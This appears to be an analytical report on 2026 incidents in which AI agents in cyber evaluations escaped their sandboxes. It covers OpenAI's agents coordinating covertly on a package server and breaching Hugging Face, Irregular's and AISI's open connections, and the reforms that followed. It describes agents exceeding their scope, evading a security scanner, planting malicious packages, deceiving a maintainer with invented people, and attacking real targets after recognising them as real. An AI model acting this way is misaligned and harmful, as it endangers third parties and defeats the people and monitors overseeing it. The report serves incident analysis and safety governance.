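| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal server | Incident responders take the server offline |
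| 7 July | Cyber evaluations restart | Not disclosed |
| 11–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI notices |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown attacker | OpenAI gets in touch the next day, as a customer |
| 19 July | A second security alert leads to ExploitGym | Incident responders begin stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its models to the break-in | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym |
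| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The company |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives | The company |

### Late May: a warning that stayed with one team

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on the server that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and left their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet from jobs that were supposed to be offline.

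An internal team noticed both at around that time. OpenAI does not reveal how the team interpreted them or whom it told. When WIRED asked why employees who knew about the message board had not told the executives responsible for security, a spokesperson only repeated that, with hindsight, an earlier response had been possible. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a companion post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The second wording is more candid, and I think most readers would agree that it is more accurate.

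An agent asking for a missing file probably did not look like an emergency. The internet access was a clearer warning because it broke an explicit restriction. It may also have gone further than anyone realised, since on 26 May agents in an unrelated job used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July break-in.

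Because these were training runs, the models were also learning from behavior that no one corrected. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* highlights OpenAI's finding that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The research prototype that later led the break-in trained during this period. If someone had escalated the May observation, OpenAI might have had both a safer test and a different model.

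### 27 June: the run continues

A month later, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network via the package server. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as the staff's own determination. OpenAI used the word "advised", which leaves open whether someone more senior heard the advice and made the decision to let the run continue.

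The responders had identified the test, the message board and the movement through the network. But they seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to the package server the day before, since OpenAI says its staff did not find evidence of this until 5 July.

OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons. One plausible explanation is that a hacking test sets off security alerts even when it is going well. Responders cannot tell a normal alert from a serious one unless they know which systems the models are allowed to attack. They might have taken the alert as a sign that the models were doing what the researchers had asked if they had no written scope showing that OpenAI's own package server was not a permitted target.

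OpenAI could also have monitored the run without stopping it. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy asked in WIRED why OpenAI wasn't monitoring these tests if it had signs that agents were attacking the server. The company already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, but did not run them on these evaluations.

### 5 July and the restart two days later

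The agents kept using the package server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and WIRED notes that OpenAI has not explained the delay. This time the responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that indicated an administrator-level takeover. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they rebuilt the server and fixed the flaw, which they also reported to the software's developer.

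This was a competent response to a hacked server, but the leaders in charge of it did not know about the message board, which the company's on-call incident responders had traced eight days earlier. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote in a post quoted by WIRED that the leaders "weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point" and that their theory that day was very different from what they know now.

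After OpenAI's staff spoke at the Black Hat security conference in August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had discovered the messages and shut down the operation in early July. But OpenAI later said that the message board was erased as a side effect of rebuilding the server. If OpenAI had erased it deliberately, its leaders would have restarted the tests knowing that the agents were secretly cooperating. The later account is probably right, because it is more detailed and fits with Stuckey's post. But it is still OpenAI's own account, and the outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research examined only the events of 7 to 13 July.

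Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI does not say who approved this. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed on 6 July, which was some evidence that it had. But agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

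The AI commentator Zvi, in *What Happened*, calls letting the models continue an "utterly insane move". That is easier to say in hindsight, but what the leaders knew on 7 July, though incomplete, should have been enough to delay the restart. The models had just taken over a server that stood between them and the internet. Fixing one flaw closed the route they had used, but did not change their tendency to look for routes or their ability to find them.

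The restart therefore called for a new decision about whether the containment was strong enough for these models. OpenAI describes repairs to the server but does not mention such a decision.

### From Hugging Face's disclosure to the shutdown

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an autonomous system of AI agents running on an unknown model and said the company had reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether its own data was affected.

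Nobody at OpenAI seems to have suspected the company's own models. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had not noticed the hack, which went on for days. Reuters based its report on people familiar with the investigation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts the delay in noticing at a week.

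Hugging Face had described a swarm of agents that worked from many short-lived sandboxes and were apparently built on a security research tool. OpenAI had been running a large hacking test with many sandboxed agents the same week. The resemblance looks obvious now, but the employee who contacted Hugging Face may not have known about the test. A list of hazardous tests in progress, with a contact for each, would have given that employee something to check.

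On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity connected with the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. These agents ran on a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, so the problem extended beyond one prototype.

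The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. Now that the information had reached people who understood it, OpenAI moved quickly. It blocked ExploitGym from running at all and announced its involvement on 21 July.

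Shutting down the research prototype took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all jobs using its family of models were shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 28 July, OpenAI announced that it had deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it, but the next day staff shut down another saved version from the same family that they had missed. The late discovery suggests that the company had no complete list of where versions of the model were running, which an executive would need to be sure that a shutdown order had been carried out.

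OpenAI's executives received regular reports during this period, and the company briefed the board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. These are the public timeline's first signs of senior involvement, and they come after the break-in. OpenAI also tightened its rules for restarting, setting conditions on each job's network access, prompts and monitoring. It did not automatically allow even lower-risk cyber evaluations to resume.

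### A more careful restart, a few weeks earlier

OpenAI already knew how to do this better. On 20 July, the day it linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in, it published an account of another unreleased model, which had posted benchmark results publicly against instructions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that OpenAI had designed this model to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture in May.

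A limited group of employees was using the model under monitoring when it misbehaved. Besides posting the results, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on, and deliberately evaded a security scanner to do so. OpenAI paused access to the model, then turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

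Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. These caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious breach for several weeks.

This restart probably came before the one on 7 July. In both cases a model had got round OpenAI's restrictions. The company treated the first case as a problem with the model and tested whether the model would behave differently, but it treated the second as a problem with a server and asked whether the server was secure. Security responders handled the second case after a server outage brought them in, so they naturally approached it as a security incident. OpenAI has since acknowledged that agents' behaviour does not always fit its existing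 categories of safety and security incidents.

The earlier case also has weaknesses. The company again writes "we" throughout and does not say who decided to restore access. Its idea of low severity is generous, since it includes an episode in which the model tried, without good reason, to get into other employees' computing environments. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly closed the public posting, but other benchmark participants had seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking entries.

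OpenAI was also slow to disclose the posting. Transformer calculates that the company did so at least ten weeks after it happened, and two months after celebrating the same model's mathematics. OpenAI withdrew the model voluntarily, although it lost the use of a system that its staff valued. This shows that people at the company could stop a model when they recognised a problem with it.

### Who approved the evaluation

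OpenAI has published a great deal about how the models got out but almost nothing about how it decided to run the test. The technical report covers the purpose of such evaluations, the design of the sandbox and the reasons for reducing safeguards, but it does not name a person or committee that approved the July runs.

OpenAI wrote in its first notice that it had reduced the safeguards intentionally, so somebody must have made that decision. The decision was OpenAI's alone. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that the maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in operating the evaluation.

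The report also contains no risk assessment for the test. The closest it comes is a passage about the research environment in general, which lists the risks that the network controls were meant to address, including uncontrolled outgoing connections and a lack of visibility into what a model was doing on the network. These were the right risks, and OpenAI writes that it had tested and validated the sandbox. But it doesn't say how strong a model the testers had in mind, or whether anyone reconsidered this when the new prototype arrived.

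OpenAI mentions no legal review before the test. Its account mentions lawyers only after the break-in, when the company brought in outside counsel and experts to assist them. It mentions the Safety Advisory Group only as one of the bodies involved in reviewing the investigation and the repairs.

OpenAI may still have approved or assessed the test, or taken legal advice, without saying so. It limited the report to technical lessons and was still reviewing its processes for responding to such incidents. It also had reason to be careful about what it published because, according to WIRED, attorneys general from 15 states had asked the company to preserve evidence, and Alabama's had issued a subpoena. But OpenAI described the testing as routine and its controls as applying to the environment as a whole, so most likely researchers ran the test under a general permission and nobody approved it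 individually.

Forlini notes that OpenAI also omitted the prompt it gave the agents. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone told the models which systems were off limits. If the company set a scope for the test, the prompt is one of the first places to look for it.

### The reforms OpenAI promised

In August, OpenAI undertook to add a protocol for misbehaving models to its existing incident-response plan. It has four main parts:

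- Severity triggers will determine which behaviour staff must escalate. OpenAI's examples are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another organisation's security controls.
- An escalation procedure will cover warnings from employees as well as from automated monitors.
- The plan will specify which teams must take part in a response.
- Decision rights will cover notifying affected parties as well as stopping and restarting an activity.

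These changes match the failures fairly well. In May the team saw unauthorised internet access and agents communicating without permission, and the new triggers would have required it to report both. Under the fourth part, someone would have been responsible for the restart on 7 July. That may be the most important change, because the people who repair a system are under pressure to get it running again and may not be the best judges of whether it should run.

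Under the 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, staff would now have to show that an alert was a false positive to keep a run going, whereas on 27 June the on-call staff apparently needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

Whether the new rule would stop a run depends on what counts as a false positive. The alert on 27 June was correct because agents were probing the network. But a responder who thought this was normal for a hacking test could still have called it a false positive and let the run continue under the new rule. The severity triggers could prevent this if they make clear that out-of-scope actions are violations even when the model is only trying to complete its task.

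OpenAI estimates that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a later test in which the company replayed the recorded activity. The monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

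The estimate is believable because agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, but it may be somewhat optimistic. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident, and a new kind of misbehaviour would be harder to detect.

OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the breach, and its staff let the run continue. An extra day's notice would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the models.

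### Evidence since August

By late October, according to Business Today, OpenAI was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations. In September, a model in training had reached the live internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. That is a large improvement on July. However, the 30-minute rule is about pausing runs, and Business Today does not report whether the reviewer paused this one.

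OpenAI also announced a framework on 16 September under which employees can flag a suspected incident for the safety and alignment teams to investigate (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). Senior safety and alignment leaders receive the reports and decide whether to look further (The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). The team that saw the message board in May would now have a formal channel for reporting it.

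But this framework is mainly for deciding what to publish. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* gives deadlines of six business days for a case that is ready for disclosure and twelve for one that needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer, particularly if they involve third parties, and OpenAI has confirmed that the Hugging Face incident would have been in that group. A report through this channel could lead someone to stop a run, but the deadlines are for public disclosure.

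The six cases OpenAI published with the framework show why the company needed one. The oldest dated from October 2025. In another, agents used the package server as a message board during training.

A simpler rule, training frontier models with no live internet access, may do as much good as the new procedures. OpenAI wrote in November that it considers it responsible to train them this way. Before the incident, some research jobs were allowed limited internet access and others none, so an employee who saw a model online had to find out which kind of job it was. Under the simpler rule, anyone who sees a model in training reach the internet knows immediately that something is wrong.

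OpenAI's means of stopping a test have also improved. In August, it was still developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company, and by November it had Control Room. There is much less public evidence about who has the authority to make decisions. OpenAI has described reviews, monitors and a faster way to stop tests, but it has not publicly identified who would have to approve a restart like the one on 7 July.

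## Tests run by outside partners: Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI supplied both the models and the sandbox for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, so it made every decision about them itself. In many other hazardous tests, a company provides an unreleased model with some of its safeguards turned off, and an outside partner provides the tasks and the environment.

Disclosures in the summer of 2026 showed that this arrangement had gone wrong at two partners. Models at Irregular had internet access that nobody had meant to give them, while AISI had chosen to give models access.

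### How the work divides

Only the company can switch off its model's filters, and it knows most about what the model can do. The partner knows which machines the test environment contains and what they connect to. The risk depends on both the model and the network. A model without filters can do little harm on a sealed network, and Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three Irregular incidents it has studied in depth. If people at each organisation review only the part they know, they could find nothing unusual and approve a test that neither organisation would have approved with the full information.

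The partners also depend on the companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators work without uniform rules, have much less power than the companies they assess, and may have conflicts of interest. An evaluator with two or three days to deliver its results is probably reluctant to tell a major customer that it needs another day to check the network.

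### The Irregular incidents

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began reviewing past ones. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. All three happened in or around Irregular's test environment, during capture-the-flag exercises in which Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
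- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- In one run, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

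Anthropic informed Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of the organisations by the time it published its findings on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

The fourth incident happened earlier, in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic's first review missed this run because it relied on an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. After finding the case in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is reassuring,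 but a company that uses its own model to look for that model's misconduct has reason to want an independent review. METR is investigating the incidents separately.

The total is now four incidents in seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model.

Other customers of Irregular had the same problem. On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website whose name matched a fictional target, then found and used credentials for the site. OpenAI had also told its models that they had no internet access. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that its evaluator's misconfiguration had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company. Meta has not published a full incident report. Irregular, a Tel Aviv startup, also lists Google as a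 customer, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*.

When several leading companies use the same tester, one mistake in its set-up can affect all of them. But a customer who finds a problem can also alert the others through the tester, which is how OpenAI heard about its own incident.

### Who should have checked the connection

Neither company has said publicly whose job it was to make sure the environment was sealed. Anthropic attributes the open connection to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and to a misconfiguration. These are different failures, because someone can set up the machines wrongly even when both sides have the same understanding of what they agreed. Anthropic says neither side knew about the misconfiguration until its July review.

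Irregular says the internet access was unintentional, but argues in the same post that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for realistic tests. If some of its tests had internet access and others did not, the two companies could easily have made different assumptions about a particular test. Irregular plans to document each challenge's set-up and assumptions with its customers "to prevent future misunderstandings", which suggests that they had not always done so.

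The most likely explanation is that each side relied on the other. Anthropic wrote the prompt that described the network as closed, but Irregular had built the network. Irregular could inspect the connection but may not have known how much Anthropic relied on it being closed. A written agreement naming who had to test the connection, and by what date, would have prevented this with very little effort.

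Anthropic could also have found the problem in its own records. It acknowledged in August that its security work that spring had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only had software review a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Checking a sample is a poor way to find a problem that occurs in a handful of runs out of many thousands.

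The two companies also disagree about how many scenarios were involved. Irregular says that its customers' disclosures all concern one underlying issue from "a single evaluation scenario" and are "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. If several scenarios were faulty, Irregular would need to review how it connects all of its scenarios rather than repair just one.

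The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also says Irregular's post gives three incompatible explanations for why a name in the test matched a real site's: its staff made a mistake, the real site was too obscure to find, or someone might have registered the name after they designed the test. Irregular's plan to recheck names before each run would fully address only the last. Irregular gave no total number of incidents, and Woodward criticises the lack of dates and of named people responsible for the corrections. He is clearly right, because a customer deciding whether to go back to Irregular would need all three.

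Responsibility also depends on how much the model was to blame. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which placed most of the blame on the environment. It later withdrew much of that judgement. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, but Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, despite considerable evidence against it. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

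Irregular supplied a network that should have been closed, and the model it received from Anthropic was more reckless than Anthropic had realised. Irregular could hardly have known how reckless the model was, since Anthropic's own tests before release had not revealed it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's open connection

AISI's incident took place between 25 and 28 July 2026, while the institute was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an existing one. It tested seven models in 122 runs on its own research systems. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it is allowed to do as a trusted testing partner, and had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would.

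In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet. AISI's figures break down as follows.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in about one run in five. The other five models had no incidents, but 44 runs are too few to prove much. A model that misbehaved in 6% of its runs would still have about a 7% chance of completing 44 without an incident.

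In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on a person being careful.

According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. It did not explain how they could and could not use the internet, and AISI adds that it did not tell them to avoid social engineering (deceiving people to gain access). AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going out of scope. But some agents went out of scope even when they had what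 they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, and the staff running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They then stopped all the runs, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models. AISI responded much faster than OpenAI did that month. But the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation itself, so it did not discover the activity until general security monitoring detected it.

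In its public account, the institute writes that the trade-off "was judged to be acceptable" with earlier models, but it does not identify the person or committee that accepted the risk. The passages of the technical report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) show that internet access was "a deliberate part of AISI's evaluation configuration", but not who decided on it. Willison was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions at all and considered the result "entirely unsurprising".

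AISI also discloses that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the hacking tests, in which the agents were most likely to misuse a connection. It made this exception because the hacking tests most needed realism, but such an exception should have had its own approval, with a date for reconsidering it.

Anthropic and OpenAI were also partly responsible, because AISI could not have disabled the filters without their permission. In its account, OpenAI does not say whether AISI asked about internet access or whether anyone at OpenAI considered the combination of an open connection and disabled filters.

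### What a rare event means over many runs

An approver needs some idea of how often a test will go wrong. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Suppose that every run carries this risk and that the runs are independent, so that one run's outcome has no effect on another's. The chance of at least one bad run in a batch of *n* is then

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^*n*

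This gives roughly 35% for 10,000 runs and about 88% for 50,000. A risk that seems negligible in a single run is therefore quite likely to materialise over a few large test campaigns. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release.

Irregular's own figure is fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. It covers much the same incidents but divides them by a different number of tests, so neither rate should be taken too literally.

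Anthropic's total covers every run in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access, across different models, tasks and environments. All the incidents came from one partner's environment. If only a tenth of the runs had an open connection, the incident rate among those would be about 1 in 2,350, and 10,000 such runs would have a 99% chance of at least one incident. An approver should look for the rate in tests with the same model and connection as the proposed test, though there may be too few of them for a precise estimate.

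The runs were not independent either. Four of Anthropic's six bad runs used the same scenario and attacked the same company, because all four contained the same unlucky name. Shared faults like this make incidents cluster. For a given average rate, more batches will pass without any incident than the formula predicts, but a batch with one incident may have several. A long clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

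In AISI's test, the runs affected each other directly. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The first such run raised the risk in the remaining runs, which is a good reason to stop a whole batch when one run goes out of scope.

AISI recorded incidents in 10 of 122 runs, a rate roughly 1,900 times that in Anthropic's review. At that rate, ten independent runs would have a 57% chance of producing at least one incident. But AISI counted any action outside the scope, such as registering an account with an outside service, whereas Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations. AISI's most serious attempts failed, so by Anthropic's criterion its count would be close to zero. The open connection, the difficulty of the task and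 the large share of runs with Mythos 5 probably account for much of the remaining difference.

The comparison is still useful because someone at AISI who had seen only a figure like 1 in 23,500 would have expected 122 runs to pass without trouble.

### What Anthropic now requires of partners

Before it resumed outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, Anthropic asked the evaluating organisations to commit to a set of practices. The evidence for the four main ones varies.

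**Verified isolation.** The sandbox should have no internet access by default and should connect only to the model itself. Before the evaluation, the partner should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviews 22 incidents and finds that 19 involved open outgoing connections, so this condition addresses the most common problem. Anthropic writes only that the configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins", without naming who should verify it. It presumably means the partner, since these are practices for partners, but the trouble at Irregular seems to have arisen because no one was named, so the contract for each test would need to say who is responsible.

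The partner should confirm that the model could, in principle, solve the challenge. It is hard to tell how much this would help, because in 9 of the 22 incidents nobody has established whether the agent could have completed its task within the scope. Giving the model a way to give up would also help, because the fourth Claude incident followed a failed attempt to abort.

The prompt should explicitly state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries as instructions. AISI's later research partly supports this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the attack on the open-source project in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued its attack in every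 sample, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that doing so would harm a real person. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples.

A direct prohibition therefore worked far better than giving the model facts from which it should have drawn the right conclusion. But at a rate of 3 in 25 (12%), ten independent runs would still have a 72% chance of at least one attack. Järviniemi and colleagues note that evaluators would often put such an instruction in the prompt instead of a summary, and this experiment did not test whether the model would obey it more reliably there. Even so, approvers should not treat a well-written prompt as a substitute for a closed network.

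**Live monitoring.** A monitor that has been given the scope should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, end any run that leaves the scope, and alert a person. Irregular explains that this is difficult because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, and existing tools flag most of the legitimate attacks. The Record quotes Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec, who replies that this is essentially what Irregular is supposed to do. A written scope makes monitoring easier because software can check whether an address is on a list of permitted targets without assessing whether an attack looks suspicious.

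Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. But another set of monitors, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go outside the test's scope. This sensibly makes internet access conditional on being able to control it.

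OpenAI had gone less far by then. On 4 August it promised to review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, but it gave no criteria for granting or refusing them and did not say who would decide. The review at least covers the right subject, because a company that considers both requests together can see when a partner is asking for an unfiltered model with unrestricted internet access.

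### Realism and the cost of waiting

Irregular and AISI both defend internet access in tests by arguing that real attackers have it. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* quotes Irregular's argument that without it, test scenarios are less realistic and companies learn less about how criminals might misuse a model. If a test without internet access underestimates a model's abilities, the company may release the model with safeguards that are too weak, which could harm many more people than a testing accident.

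This is a serious argument, but it doesn't justify a completely open connection. AISI mainly wanted its agents to be able to download tools. A partner can often put those tools inside the sandbox or allow connections only to a short list of addresses. Anthropic runs most of its cyber evaluations without any connection. Restricted routes also need monitoring because they can fail, as OpenAI's package server did. The case for open access is strongest when a test is meant to measure something a copy can't reproduce, such as whether a model can gather information about a target across the whole internet. Even then, the agent may only need to read, and a gateway could block most attempts to post, upload or register an account.

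Another weakness of sealed tests is that models increasingly recognise them. Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier models partly because it more often considered that someone might be testing its behaviour. This awareness is a serious problem for testing whether a model would refrain from attacking a real person, but less of one for measuring ability, since a model that knows it is in an exercise can still try its hardest. Researchers cannot ethically test restraint by giving a model real people to attack, so they will have to make better simulations and, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend, treat misbehaviour in simulations as a warning even when the model says it knows nothing is real.

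Pausing tests also carries risk. While a partner repairs its test environment, the company learns less about its new models, and if it still releases them on schedule, the pause has shifted risk from the test to the public. The company can avoid this by delaying the release, which costs money, or by continuing with the tests that are easiest to contain. Anthropic restarted its internal tests after a brief pause, with new monitoring and stronger isolation for the high-risk ones. AISI planned to resume most of its work before its riskiest cyber evaluations. For most purposes, treating the riskiest tests separately seems better than stopping all tests or carrying on as before, provided that someone decides which tests are the riskiest before the pressure to resume begins.

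### Records and shared standards

A test run by two organisations also leaves two sets of records. The company usually has the transcripts of what its model wrote, while the partner knows how it configured the network. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary from October 2026, asks whether an evaluator that discovers a faulty set-up three months later could tell a customer which of the customer's tests had used it. It proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", modelled on software companies' records of which version they ran, how it was configured, who approved it and what had changed.

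A receipt of this kind would have helped Anthropic, which missed its fourth incident because it did not know which tests had an internet connection. It then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection. With a reliable record of each test's network settings, it could have started with far fewer transcripts.

Irregular now recommends that a company and its outside partner agree on how to exchange transcripts before anything goes wrong. For their investigation, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts and a larger group could read redacted versions.

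Irregular promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, including standards for internet access, but gave no publication date. OpenAI said it would take part. Some groundwork existed before the incidents. Early in 2026, experts reviewed a paper by RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, that links different kinds of outside access to closed models with their risks and ways to reduce them. In September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge was voluntary, and NPR found that the evaluators still had no common rules.

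On 16 October, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents, which are the nearest thing to a shared standard. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend a strict list of permitted network connections, a defined scope for each agent, and checks that the monitoring and shutdown systems work before anyone restarts an agent. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that organisations should carry out a structured risk assessment before starting an evaluation.

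Under the practices, an organisation's senior leadership should also be satisfied with the level of risk before an evaluation starts or resumes. This would have required a new decision at AISI. A test like Irregular's involves two organisations, and the leadership of each could be satisfied because it believed the other had checked the network. To prevent this, the organisations would have to exchange risk assessments before either approved the test.

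## Microsoft's test in India and the disputed legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo

When two organisations run a test together, each can wrongly assume that the other has checked it. One remedy is a joint approval body. In 2021, Microsoft, which was building products on OpenAI's models, set up a joint approval process with OpenAI, run by a body that became known as the Deployment Safety Board.

Former OpenAI employees have described two occasions when someone bypassed the board or tried to. In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, allegedly told a senior colleague that the company's lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go to the board. There is some dispute over both accounts, which is hard to settle because little of the written record from the time is public.

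### What the board had to approve

Microsoft described the board in an October 2023 paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to go to the board before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment presumably covers the use of an OpenAI model in a Microsoft product such as Bing.

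For each review, staff documented in detail how the companies had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including through adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product, because it could add further protections at that stage and measure whether they worked.

This was a good design for its time because it required written evidence and let each company see what the other was doing. But Microsoft's paper does not name the board's members or explain how many came from each company, how they voted, or whether one company could go ahead if the other objected. In August 2024, two members of the US Congress asked Altman for details that the companies had apparently not published: what the threshold was, how the board reached its decisions, who could veto a release, and when a product could bypass review (Warren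 and Trahan, 2024).

The board's remit also depended on the words "release" and "deployment", so, like the frameworks companies publish today, it did not clearly cover tests. This ambiguity mattered when Microsoft tested a model on the public.

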